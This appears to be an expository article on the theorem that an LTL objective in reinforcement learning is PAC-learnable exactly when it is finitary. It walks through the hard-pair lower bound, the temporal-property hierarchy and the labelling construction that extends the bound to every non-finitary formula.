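# The Proof That Only Finitary LTL Objectives Are PAC-Learnable

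## What the theorem says and the concepts it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions in an environment and observing the results. The task is usually specified with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the environment, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Good reward functions are hard to write, so some researchers instead use linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that computer scientists first used for checking programs. An LTL task is a formula about the whole future, such as "eventually reach the goal" or "never crash", and the agent tries to make the formula come true with the highest possible probability.

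For some algorithms that learn from rewards, one can calculate beforehand how many trials they need to return behaviour that is very probably close to the best possible. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that only a narrow class of LTL tasks permits the same guarantee: formulas whose truth or falsity can always be determined within a fixed number of steps. This class includes "reach the goal within 15 steps", but not "eventually reach the goal" or "never crash".

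### Environments and policies

The environments in the theorem are Markov decision processes (MDPs) with finitely many states, one of them the starting state, and finitely many actions. The probability distribution over the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on time or earlier events.

Suppose a delivery robot has three states: dock, goal and crash. It starts at the dock, where it has two actions. Driving slowly brings it to the goal with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves it at the dock. Driving fast brings it to the goal with probability 0.9 and into a crash with probability 0.1. Once it reaches the goal or crashes, it stays in that state forever.

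A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may choose at random, and it may use the whole history rather than just the current state. Fixing a policy determines the probabilities of the MDP's runs, which are infinite sequences of states. A robot that always drives slowly reaches the goal with probability 1, because the chance that it is still at the dock after n steps is 0.8^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. A robot that always drives fast reaches the goal with probability 0.9.

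For some tasks, the best policy depends on the history. Suppose the robot has to reach the goal within three steps. The best policy is to drive slowly twice and then, if the robot is still at the dock, drive fast. It succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.936. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot count steps, and no such policy gets much above 0.90. Yang and colleagues therefore let the learner return any policy, including history-dependent ones, so their impossibility result does not depend on restricting the learner to simple policies.

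### Formulas and satisfaction probability

The building blocks of an LTL formula are atomic propositions, statements such as "goal" or "crash" that are true or false of a single state. The ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine them, and four temporal operators refer to the present and later moments of a run. At moment i:

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at moment i + 1.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds at moment i and at every later moment.
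- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds at moment i or at some later moment.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some moment j, no earlier than i, and φ holds at every moment from i up to but not including j.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at moment 0. "Eventually reach the goal" is written F goal, and "never crash" is written G ¬crash. Operators can be nested. For example, F G up means that "up" is true forever from some moment on.

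A labelling function connects the MDP to the formula by assigning to each state the set of atomic propositions true there. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that a run of that policy, read as a sequence of labels, satisfies the formula. This probability is the quantity to maximize, as expected total reward is in ordinary reinforcement learning. An optimal policy has the highest satisfaction probability available, and an epsilon-optimal policy comes within epsilon (ε) of it. In the robot example, slow driving has a satisfaction probability of 1 for both F goal and G ¬crash, and fast driving has 0.9 for both.

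An LTL objective scores each run 1 if the run satisfies it and 0 if not. A run that reaches the goal after a billion steps satisfies F goal as fully as one that reaches it immediately, and a run that crashes after a billion steps fails G ¬crash completely. A discounted reward gives later events less weight, but an LTL objective does not, and this is why non-finitary objectives are not PAC-learnable.

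### What the learner can observe

The learner knows the states, actions, labels and formula, but must learn about the transition probabilities from samples. Yang and colleagues define a learning algorithm as a pair of procedures. The sampling procedure uses everything seen so far to choose which state and action to sample next. After N samples, the learning procedure uses the collected data to produce a policy. Only this final policy is evaluated, so failures during sampling do not count against the algorithm.

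With a generative model, the sampling procedure may choose any state and any action and receive a random next state from the true distribution, even if the agent would need a thousand steps to reach the chosen state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner can only continue from the state where it has just landed or reset to the starting state. Kearns and Singh (2002) remark in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that this kind of reset, which Claude-Nicolas Fiechter had assumed in 1994, makes learning easier than in the standard setting, where the agent moves through the environment without interruption.

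A learner with a generative model can imitate any reinforcement-learning algorithm exactly by querying only the state that algorithm would be in. Any formula that can be learned by reinforcement learning can therefore also be learned with a generative model. If no algorithm can learn a formula with a generative model, then no reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn it either, with or without resets. Yang and colleagues prove impossibility for generative models and possibility for reinforcement learning with resets, which is the stronger form of each result.

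### The guarantee

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard that Leslie Valiant introduced for machine learning in 1984. "Approximately" refers to the margin ε. "Probably" refers to a second number, delta (δ), the failure probability that one is prepared to accept, since any learner can have bad luck with its samples. Write V(π) for the satisfaction probability of the policy π that the algorithm returns, and V* for the best satisfaction probability in the environment. The requirement is

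P( V(π) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the outer probability is over the samples. For the robot and F goal, V* is 1. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the whole learning process must have at least a 95% chance of ending in a policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.9 or more.

An LTL formula is PAC-learnable if one algorithm meets this requirement in every MDP, under every labelling function, and for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, using a number of samples N that is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. The constants in the polynomial may depend on the formula but not on the transition probabilities.

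The algorithm must be chosen before the environment. Otherwise, one could choose an algorithm that ignores its samples and outputs the best policy for that environment, and every formula would be learnable.

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, Yang (2025) defends the ban on transition probabilities on the ground that the bound should contain only quantities available to the learner. That seems right, although the ban may appear to make the impossibility too easy. If the bound were 100 divided by the smallest transition probability, it would be finite in every environment, but somebody who did not know that probability could not tell when to stop sampling. The point is still relevant because, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), PAC guarantees for LTL depend on internal parameters of the MDP that are typically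 unknown, such as the smallest transition probability.

The requirement that the bound be polynomial matters much less. Yang drops it in the thesis and requires only some finite bound that is a function of the same four quantities, and the impossibility result still holds.

### Guarantee, safety and finitary formulas

Whether a formula is learnable depends on what a finite part of a run can establish about it. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, had already classified temporal properties this way for program verification. They start from a set L of finite sequences and look at the prefixes (finite beginnings) of an infinite run.

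A formula is a guarantee formula if there is a set L of finite sequences such that a run satisfies the formula exactly when at least one of its prefixes is in L. The standard example is F goal, for which L contains the finite sequences in which the goal appears. If a run satisfies F goal, an observer learns this after finitely many steps. The observer never learns that a run fails to satisfy it, because a robot that has sat at the dock for a million steps may still leave and reach the goal.

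A formula is a safety formula if there is a set L of finite sequences such that a run satisfies the formula exactly when all its prefixes are in L. For G ¬crash, L is the set of finite sequences without a crash. An observer knows that this formula has failed as soon as a crash occurs, but can never be sure that the run satisfies it. The negation of a guarantee formula is a safety formula, and vice versa.

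A formula is finitary if it has a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H moments get the same verdict. For example, "reach the goal within three steps", starting from the dock, is written X goal ∨ X X goal ∨ X X X goal. Moments 0 to 3 determine the verdict, so H is 4.

The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety formulas. It is easy to show that every finitary formula is both. Suppose the first H moments of a run determine whether it satisfies φ, and let L be the set of sequences of length H after which φ must be true. A run satisfies φ exactly when it has a prefix in L, so φ is a guarantee formula. The same H moments determine whether the run satisfies the negation of φ, so the negation is also a guarantee formula, and φ is therefore a safety formula.

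For the converse, suppose φ is both a guarantee formula and a safety formula. Then every run has a prefix that settles φ. If φ is true of the run, some prefix confirms it because φ is a guarantee formula, and if φ is false, some prefix refutes it because φ is a safety formula. We still have to show that a single length H is enough for all runs. Call a finite sequence unsettled if it neither confirms nor refutes φ. Every prefix of an unsettled sequence is also unsettled, so these sequences form a tree, and each has finitely many one-step extensions because there are finitely many possible labels. If the tree were infinite, then by König's lemma it would contain an infinite path, which would be a run that no prefix settles. That is impossible, so the tree is finite, and any H greater than the length of its longest sequence is enough. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, in *On Bounded Specifications*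 (2001), take the same fact from topology, where properties of this kind are the sets that are both open and closed.

Four wider classes complete the hierarchy. Obligation formulas are logical combinations of guarantee and safety formulas. A recurrence formula is true when infinitely many prefixes are in L, and a persistence formula is true when all but finitely many prefixes are in L. Reactivity formulas are logical combinations of recurrence and persistence formulas, and include everything LTL can express. The table gives the narrowest class that contains each of six tasks listed in Yang's thesis.

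| Formula | Task | Can a prefix confirm it? | Can a prefix refute it? | Class | PAC-learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X X drop | A robotic arm drops an item at exactly step two | Yes | Yes | Finitary | Yes |
| F goal | A car eventually reaches the top of a hill | Yes | No | Guarantee | No |
| G up | A pole on a cart always stays upright | No | Yes | Safety | No |
| F goal ∧ G ¬water | An agent reaches the goal and never steps on water | No | Only if it touches water | Obligation | No |
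| G F check | A monitor runs health checks infinitely often | No | No | Recurrence | No |
| F G up | A pendulum eventually stays upright for good | No | No | Persistence | No |

A small change in wording can move a formula into a different class. ¬crash U goal ("reach the goal without crashing first") is a guarantee formula, because nothing that happens after the robot arrives matters. It is still not finitary, because the robot may go on forever without crashing or arriving.

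Of the eight tasks in Yang's list, only the arm's is finitary. Finitary formulas also seem rare in software verification. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a documentation page for the temporal-logic software library Spot, classifies 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. Of these, 37 are safety formulas, 12 are recurrence formulas, and the other six fall into four further classes; none is finitary. Among 200 randomly generated formulas, though, 59 are finitary. This suggests that people seldom want to specify finitary objectives, even though finitary formulas are easy to find.

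The name "finitary" can mislead readers of the older literature, because Manna and Pnueli use "finitary property" for any set of finite sequences. Spot has no name for the class of formulas that are both safety and guarantee. Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, lists only six classes, with "response" in place of "recurrence". Yang and colleagues use a version that includes the finitary formulas as a seventh class.

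### The theorem

An LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary.

The "if" half of the theorem is that for every finitary formula, some reinforcement-learning algorithm returns an epsilon-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ in any MDP, using a number of samples fixed in advance. The "only if" half is that for any other formula, every algorithm fails to meet this guarantee in some MDP, whatever rule sets the number of samples and even with a generative model. The proof of this half uses a pair of MDPs that differ only in which action leads to the goal side when a rare exit occurs.

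So the negative half of the theorem concerns the worst environment. An algorithm may well learn F goal quickly for the delivery robot, where slow driving works one time in five. The theorem is also compatible with algorithms whose policies become optimal in the limit of unlimited samples. It rules out any number of samples that is fixed without knowing the transition probabilities and is enough in every environment.

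Adding a deadline makes the objective learnable but changes the task. Without a deadline, the robot's best policy for F goal is to always drive slowly, and it never crashes. With a deadline of three steps, the best policy takes a risk on the last step and crashes with probability 0.064. A deadline of 15 steps lowers that probability to about 0.004. In an environment where progress is slower, the same 15-step deadline could distort behaviour badly, and the person who sets it does not know how slow progress is.

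### Where the theorem came from

Kearns and Singh had met a related difficulty with rewards. For discounted rewards, where each step's reward counts for a factor γ less than the one before, they showed that everything after about

T = (1 / (1 − γ)) × ln( R / (ε(1 − γ)) )

steps adds at most ε to the total, R being the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 47 steps, and all the numbers in the formula are known beforehand. For the average reward per step over an unlimited future there is no such cut-off. Their example has two states and one action: the agent earns nothing in the starting state, leaves it with some tiny probability at each step, and from then on earns a large reward for ever. If the tiny probability is one in a million, the agent needs around a million steps to come near its long-run average. Any bound for finite time must therefore take account of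 the mixing time, roughly the time a policy needs to settle into its long-run behaviour. This is only a cousin of the later theorem, however. With a single action there is nothing to learn, and the delay lies in collecting the reward.

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, came closer. In their example, the task is to stay in a good state forever, and the agent chooses between two actions, each of which keeps it there with some probability at each step. An action with probability exactly 1 satisfies the task with certainty, while one with probability 0.999 has about a 37% chance of keeping the agent there for a thousand steps but probability 0 of keeping it there forever. The best choice therefore depends on whether a probability is exactly 1 or slightly less, and no finite number of trials is certain to distinguish the two cases.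 With discounted rewards, a slightly wrong model of the environment leads to only a slightly worse policy (the Simulation Lemma), but the example shows that this does not hold for LTL. Littman and colleagues therefore changed the logic so that each temporal operator expires at random. They did not ask which other formulas have the same problem.

Cambridge Yang and Michael Carbin at MIT and Michael Littman at Brown University answered that question for all of LTL. They posted the proof in November 2021 as *Reinforcement Learning for General LTL Objectives Is Intractable* and published it at the AI conference IJCAI in 2022 under a milder title, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. While their paper was under review, Rajeev Alur and colleagues released a separate theorem about safety formulas, which Yang and colleagues describe as a weaker version of their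 own. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), a follow-up, extended the positive half of the result beyond LTL.

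## The lower bound for "eventually reach the goal"

Yang and colleagues first prove the negative half of the theorem for a single formula, F h, which means "eventually reach the state h". Their environment resembles Kearns and Singh's example, in which the agent leaves its starting state with a tiny probability at each step, except that the agent now has two actions. The action it is taking when it leaves determines whether it reaches the goal, and it cannot find out which action is right without observing a departure.

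### The hard pair

In its simplest form the hard pair consists of two MDPs, M1 and M2, with the same three states and the same two actions, a1 and a2. The agent starts in the waiting state g. At every step there, whichever action it takes, it stays in g with probability 1 − p and leaves with probability p, where p lies strictly between 0 and 1. M1 and M2 differ only in where it goes when it leaves:

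| | Leaving with a1 leads to | Leaving with a2 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | h (the goal) | q (the other side) |
| M2 | q (the other side) | h (the goal) |

Once the agent is in h or q, it stays there forever.

For example, a robot waits at a gate that opens at random, on average once every 1/p steps. At each step the robot faces left or right, and when the gate opens it rolls through in the direction it is facing. One direction leads to the goal and the other into a pit, but the robot cannot see which is which while it waits.

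If the agent knew which MDP it was in, the task would be easy. In M1, a policy that always takes a1 reaches h with probability 1, just as slow driving did for the delivery robot. A policy that always takes a2 ends up in q with probability 1. In M2 it is the other way round. The best satisfaction probability V* is therefore 1 in both MDPs, and the policy that is perfect in one of them is worthless in the other. (Readers who consult the thesis should note that Yang renames the states there: q is the waiting state, g the goal and h the other side.)

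The general form replaces each of the three states with a chain of states:

- The waiting region is g_0, …, g_l. The agent starts at g_0 and moves along the chain one state at a time, whatever it does. At the last waiting state, g_l, it returns to an earlier state g_k with probability 1 − p and exits with probability p.
- The goal side is h_0, …, h_v. The agent enters at h_0, walks to h_v, jumps back to h_u and then cycles between h_u and h_v forever.
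- The other side is q_0, …, q_n, where the agent enters at q_0 and ends up cycling between q_m and q_n.

As before, M1 and M2 differ only in which action at g_l leads to h_0 and which to q_0. The six numbers k, l, u, v, m and n determine the shape, and when all six are zero, the result is the simple pair. The general pair has l + v + n + 3 states, whatever the value of p.

The longer chains make no difference for F h_0, because a run satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches h_0. Yang and colleagues need the longer chains for formulas whose truth depends on longer patterns of labels. The proof below works for every shape.

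### Each policy's two success probabilities add up to 1

Take any policy π, however complicated, and write V1(π) and V2(π) for the probabilities that it reaches the goal in M1 and in M2. The first step of the proof, Proposition B.1 in the paper, is that

V1(π) + V2(π) = 1.

To see why, imagine running the same policy in both MDPs. Until the exit, the agent sees nothing but waiting states and its own actions, and at g_l it exits with probability p whichever action it takes. The time of the exit and the actions up to that time therefore have the same distribution in M1 as in M2. Let E_i be the event that the exit happens at step i. In M1 the agent reaches the goal if it was taking a1 at that moment, and in M2 if it was taking a2. So

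V1(π) = Σ P(a1 at the exit | E_i) × P(E_i)

V2(π) = Σ P(a2 at the exit | E_i) × P(E_i)

where the sums run over all steps i. For each i the two conditional probabilities add up to 1, because the agent takes one action or the other. Adding the two lines leaves the sum of the P(E_i), which is 1 because the agent exits sooner or later with probability 1.

For example, in the simple pair with p = 0.1, a policy that alternates between the actions, starting with a1, reaches the goal with probability 0.526 in M1 and 0.474 in M2. A policy that chooses between the actions with equal probability at every step reaches the goal with probability 0.5 in both.

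A policy with memory can't do better in this pair of MDPs by learning while it runs. Only the exit gives the agent information about the MDP, and the agent can't return after exiting, so it has to do all its learning beforehand, from samples.

Now suppose the allowed loss ε is below 1/2. Since V* is 1 in both MDPs, a policy π that was ε-optimal in both would have V1(π) and V2(π) each at least 1 − ε, which is more than 1/2. Their sum would then exceed 1. So no policy is ε-optimal in both MDPs.

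The condition on ε is necessary because, for ε = 1/2, the policy that tosses a coin at every step is ε-optimal in both MDPs without any samples. Yang and colleagues leave the condition out of the statement of their lemma and introduce it in the proof. The omission is harmless because a PAC algorithm has to work for every ε above zero. Below 1/2, the exact value of ε doesn't affect how many samples the learner needs on this pair, because it has to pick the right MDP whether the allowed loss is 0.49 or 0.001.

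### What the learner knows if it sees no exit

The learner queries the generative model N times and then returns a policy. Only queries at g_l can help it, because all other transitions are deterministic and the same in both MDPs. If a query at g_l produces an exit, the learner knows which MDP it is in, since, for instance, a1 leads to h_0 only in M1.

If none of the N queries produces an exit, the data are equally likely under M1 and M2, so they give the learner no evidence about which MDP it is querying. The probability of a data set is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. Without an exit, each factor is the same in both MDPs, namely 1 − p for a query at g_l and 1 for a query anywhere else. This holds even if the learner chooses each query based on earlier answers, because the same answers lead to the same choices.

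Write ζ1 for the probability that the learner returns an ε-optimal policy in M1, given that it has seen no exit, and ζ2 for the same probability in M2. Every data set without an exit leads the learner to some policy, and that policy is ε-optimal in at most one of the two MDPs. Since each such data set is equally probable in M1 and M2, it follows that

ζ1 + ζ2 ≤ 1,

and so at least one of them is no greater than 1/2. This is Lemma 2 of the paper.

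It remains to work out how often the learner sees no exit. Each query produces one with probability at most p, so all N queries miss with probability at least (1 − p)^N. Yang and colleagues then make an assumption in the learner's favour, namely that after seeing even one exit it always returns an ε-optimal policy. Even so, in at least one of the two MDPs it fails with probability at least

½ (1 − p)^N.

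A PAC learner may fail with probability at most δ in either MDP, so (1 − p)^N can be at most 2δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives Lemma 3:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

This bound applies even to a learner that knows p and knows that its environment is either M1 or M2. Such a learner only has to find out which of the two it is in, but it still has to wait for a rare event to do so.

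### The bound in numbers

The table gives the smallest whole number N that satisfies the inequality, for three values of the allowed failure probability.

| Exit probability p | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 22 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 230 | 390 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 2,302 | 3,911 |
| One in a million | 1.61 million | 2.30 million | 3.91 million |

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly ln(1/(2δ))/p. Cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of samples by only about 2.4, whereas making the exit ten times rarer multiplies it by ten.

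Suppose we set δ = 0.1 and allow the learner 1,000 samples. For this pair of MDPs, that is ample if p is 0.01. If p is 0.001, the learner fails in one of the two MDPs with probability at least 0.18. If p is one in a million, this lower bound rises to 0.4995, so the learner does little better than random guessing.

A coin toss, however, succeeds half the time, so the inequality rules out nothing when δ is 1/2 or more. Yang and colleagues, explaining the pair informally, say that the agent cannot guarantee any non-zero chance of learning a policy that satisfies F h. That is too strong for two actions, but it becomes correct if more actions are allowed. With m actions and m MDPs, in each of which a different action leads to the goal and all the others lead to q, the same argument shows that a policy's m success probabilities add up to 1. A learner that has seen no exit therefore succeeds with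 probability at most 1/m in at least one of the MDPs, and a large enough m makes this smaller than any fixed positive number. The theorem needs only the two-action case, because a PAC algorithm has to work for every δ, and failure for δ below 1/2 rules it out.

### A simple learner that matches the bound

The lower bound above is the highest possible for this pair, because a simple learner achieves it. The learner queries g_l N times with action a1. If it sees an exit to h_0, it returns the policy "always a1", and if it sees an exit to q_0, it returns "always a2". If it sees no exit, it picks between the two policies with a fair coin toss. It fails only when it sees no exit in all N queries and then picks the wrong policy. This happens with probability exactly ½ (1 − p)^N in both MDPs, so the numbers in the table are sufficient as well as necessary.

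In the simple pair, this learner does not need a generative model. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent starts in g and stays there until it exits, so each of its steps is a query at g. In the longer versions, the agent has to go around the waiting loop between attempts, which takes l − k + 1 steps each time.

The learner tosses the coin once and then returns a deterministic policy, which is optimal with probability 1/2. If it instead returned a policy that chose between the actions at random, that policy would have value 1/2 in both MDPs and would never be ε-optimal. The difference matters because the PAC requirement concerns the probability that the returned policy is ε-optimal.

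The coin also raises the question of whether the proof covers learners that make random choices. Yang and colleagues define the sampling and learning procedures as fixed functions of the data, which leaves no room for a coin. For such a deterministic learner one can in fact prove slightly more. Apart from the exit, nothing in the hard pair happens by chance, so a deterministic learner that sees no exit always ends up with the same data and returns the same policy. That policy fails in at least one of the two MDPs, every time. The failure probability there is at least (1 − p)^N, without the factor ½, and the learner needs

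N ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1 that is 22 samples at p = 0.1 instead of 16, and 2,302 at p = 0.001 instead of 1,609.

The bound with 2δ also holds for randomised learners. We can treat a randomised learner as drawing all its random numbers before it starts and then running deterministically. Whatever numbers it draws, its failure probabilities in M1 and M2 add up to at least (1 − p)^N. Their averages over the draws therefore also add up to at least (1 − p)^N, so at least one average is ½ (1 − p)^N or more.

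*Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems* (2017) also treats randomised algorithms as probability distributions over deterministic ones. It uses Yao's minimax principle, which replaces a randomised algorithm on a fixed input with a deterministic algorithm on a random input. For the hard pair, the random input would be M1 or M2 with equal probability. Every deterministic learner then fails with probability at least ½ (1 − p)^N, so every randomised learner does too.

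### The learner fixes N before anyone chooses p

For any fixed p the lower bound is finite, so Lemma 3 does not by itself show that F h is unlearnable. F h is unlearnable because the definition of PAC-learnability fixes the algorithm, and the rule that computes N from ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, before the MDP and its p are chosen.

The simple pair has three states and two actions for every value of p. So for given ε and δ, the rule produces the same N whether p is one in ten or one in a trillion. Whatever N is, as long as δ is below 1/2, one can then choose

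p < 1 − (2δ)^(1/N),

and ½ (1 − p)^N is greater than δ. Suppose the rule gives a billion samples for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. If p is one in a billion, the learner still fails in one of the two MDPs with probability at least 0.18.

This argument assumes only that N is finite, so a rule that grows exponentially in 1/ε, or faster, fails for the same reason as a polynomial one. Yang can therefore drop the polynomial requirement in his thesis without changing the proof.

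The argument depends on making the exit rarer without adding states. Requiring n fair coin tosses in a row to come up heads would also make an exit rare, with probability 1/2^n, but the MDP would need about n states to track the tosses. A rule that grew exponentially with the number of states could allow for this, so such an exit would rule out only polynomial bounds. In the hard pair, the exit is rare because of a single transition probability, which none of the four quantities in the rule reflects. The argument would fail if a lower limit on p were known, since N could then take it into account.

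If p is fixed before the number of samples is chosen, some number is enough for each MDP. For the pair with p = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, that number is 1,609. A learner could also keep querying g_l until it saw an exit. It would then always learn the right action, after 1/p queries on average. But the number of queries could not be bounded in advance, and in an environment without any exit the learner would never stop.

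*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* contains a general algorithm of this kind for tasks of the form "eventually reach the goal". In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every non-zero transition probability is at least 1/2^k, and it allows a loss and a failure probability of 1/2^k each. On the hard pair, this assumption becomes true at stage 10 when p = 0.001 and at stage 20 when p is one in a million. The failure probabilities of all the stages have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and every policy the algorithm returns from some stage onwards is optimal.

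Which stage that is depends on the transition probabilities, so neither the algorithm nor anyone watching it can tell when it has got there.

The same order of moves is standard in statistics. In *On Bayes risk lower bounds*, Chen, Guntuboyina and Zhang (2014) describe worst-case analysis as a game in which a statistician chooses an estimator, and an adversary who knows that choice picks the worst parameter. They object that this can be too pessimistic, because the worst parameter may hardly ever occur in practice. As an alternative, they assume a probability distribution over the parameters and look for an estimator that does well on average.

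For the hard pair, the number of samples needed then depends almost entirely on the distribution assumed for p. If p is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the chance that N queries all miss is 1/(N + 1) on average, and four samples bring the average failure probability down to 0.1. If instead every order of magnitude between one in a billion and one is equally likely, the learner needs about nine million samples. The objection is fair, but in an unknown environment there is usually little reason to prefer either assumption. A low average failure probability across environments also doesn't guarantee a low one in the particular environment the agent is in.

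### The argument as a hypothesis test

Statisticians call this kind of proof Le Cam's two-point method, after Lucien Le Cam. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes the method as finding two parameter values that are well separated but produce almost indistinguishable data. An estimator that was accurate for both values could be used to tell them apart reliably, which is impossible when the data are so similar.

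Here the two "parameter values" are M1 and M2, which are well separated in the sense that no policy is ε-optimal in both. A PAC learner would provide the test, because one could run it and name the MDP in which the returned policy is ε-optimal. This answer would be right with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever MDP the learner was run on.

The total variation distance between the two distributions of the data limits how well any test can distinguish them. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the learner spends all N queries at g_l, the probability of seeing no exit is (1 − p)^N in both MDPs, while any dataset with an exit can occur in only one of them. The distance is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. By Le Cam's inequality, the error probability of any test, in the worse of the two cases, is at least half of 1 minus the distance, or ½ (1 − p)^N,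 the same figure as before.

The classical method assumes that the learner has no control over the data, but a reinforcement learner chooses what to observe. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains that this usually makes lower bounds harder to prove, because how informative the data are depends on the learner's decisions. The hard pair avoids this problem because no query produces an exit with probability greater than p.

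The hard pair also differs from the usual applications of the method in the effect of a mistake. Suppose the task is to estimate a coin's bias to within ε. Two coins are hard to tell apart only if their biases are close, and then confusing them adds little error to the estimate. The resulting lower bound grows as ε shrinks but is finite for every ε. In the hard pair, the data from M1 and M2 become harder to tell apart as p shrinks, but choosing the wrong action still lowers the probability of success from 1 to 0.

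With a discounted reward, the loss from choosing the wrong action would shrink along with p. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching h, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, then when p is one in a million, even the best policy has an expected reward of only about 0.000009. Either action is then good enough for any reasonable ε. A 15-step deadline has a similar effect, since the best policy reaches h in time with probability only about 0.000015.

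The same obstacle arises in checking a policy the agent already has. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, ask whether one can establish from samples that a given policy reaches a target with probability 1. As proof, they look for a certificate that assigns each state a number, its rank, such that outside the target the rank falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step. Their example is again a state that the agent leaves with a small probability p. They derive a lower bound of log δ / log(1 − p) samples for learning a certificate, and conclude that no number of samples computed only from δ and the numbers of states and actions is always enough.

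Their bound has no factor of 2 because they assume that a learner cannot produce a correct certificate until it has seen the agent leave. This assumption is doubtful because, in their three-state example, the ranks 2, 1 and 0 along the path to the target form a valid certificate for every positive p, so a learner could guess them.

The paper's parallel claim about checking a proposed certificate is better supported. A checker must accept these ranks if the rare exit exists and reject them if it does not, but it cannot tell the two cases apart until it samples an exit. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ in both cases, it needs enough samples N that (1 − p)^N ≤ δ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.001, that is 2,197 samples.

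## Extending the lower bound to every non-finitary formula

Yang and colleagues extend the bound from F h_0 to all non-finitary formulas without a new statistical argument. They keep the hard pair and change only the labels on its states, so that a run satisfies the new formula if it reaches the goal side and violates it if it reaches the other side. An algorithm that learned the new formula on this pair would also learn F h_0, which takes at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. The harder part of the proof is showing that such labels exist for every non-finitary formula.

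### Uncommittable words

A letter is the set of atomic propositions that are true at one moment, and a word is a sequence of letters. The labelling function turns a run of an MDP into an infinite word. A formula accepts the words that satisfy it and rejects all others. For a finite word w, w^i means i copies of w in a row, and w^∞ means w repeated forever.

Take the formula G a and the word a, a, a, …. The formula accepts this word, but if ¬a appears after any number of a's, the formula rejects the result. Somebody who reads the word letter by letter can therefore never commit to the verdict "true". Yang and colleagues call such a word uncommittable, and they define it with four finite words, w_a, w_b, w_c and w_d:

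- w_a w_b^∞ is an uncommittable accepting word of φ if φ accepts it but rejects w_a w_b^i w_c w_d^∞ for every i.
- w_a w_b^∞ is an uncommittable rejecting word of φ if φ rejects it but accepts w_a w_b^i w_c w_d^∞ for every i.

Here w_a is a prefix, w_b is the part that repeats, and w_c w_d^∞ is the continuation that reverses whether the formula is satisfied. The words w_a and w_c may be empty.

The reversal has to work for every i because the agent leaves the waiting loop of the hard pair at a random time. The states beyond the exit have the same labels no matter when the agent arrives, so the same continuation has to reverse the verdict after any number of rounds of the loop.

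Finitary formulas fail this condition. Suppose the delivery robot has to reach the goal within three steps. If it stays at the dock forever, it violates the formula. If it has spent one, two or three moments at the dock, moving to the goal reverses the verdict. After four moments, the deadline has passed and nothing can reverse it.

### Labelling the hard pair

Given an uncommittable word, Yang and colleagues write the four finite words onto the states of the hard pair, one letter per state:

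| Kind of word | Waiting states g | Goal side h | Other side q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | w_a, then w_b on the loop | w_b, repeating | w_c, then w_d repeating |
| Rejecting | w_a, then w_b on the loop | w_c, then w_d repeating | w_b, repeating |

Suppose the word is accepting and the agent goes round the waiting loop i times before it exits. If it exits to the goal side, the run produces the word w_a w_b^i w_b^∞ = w_a w_b^∞, which φ accepts. If it exits to the other side, the run produces w_a w_b^i w_c w_d^∞, which φ rejects. For a rejecting word, the two sides swap labels, so a run to the goal side still produces a word that φ accepts.

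The agent exits with probability 1 under every policy, so in both MDPs the probability that a policy satisfies φ equals the probability that it reaches h_0 (Lemma 4). The same policies are therefore ε-optimal for φ and for F h_0. The labels are identical in the two MDPs, so they don't help the learner tell M1 from M2. The lower bound for F h_0 therefore applies unchanged to every non-finitary formula φ (Lemma 5).

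If A, B, C and D are the lengths of w_a, w_b, w_c and w_d, the pair has A + 2B + C + D states. That number depends on the formula but not on p, so one can still make the exit rarer after the learner has fixed N.

The printed construction contains a small error in the numbering of the states. The states in each region start at 0, so the last waiting state should have the number A + B − 1, but Yang and colleagues give A + B. The last states on the two sides are also one too high, and Yang repeats the error in his thesis. The correct values are:

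| Kind of word | k | l | u | v | m | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | A | A + B − 1 | 0 | B − 1 | C | C + D − 1 |
| Rejecting | A | A + B − 1 | C | C + D − 1 | 0 | B − 1 |

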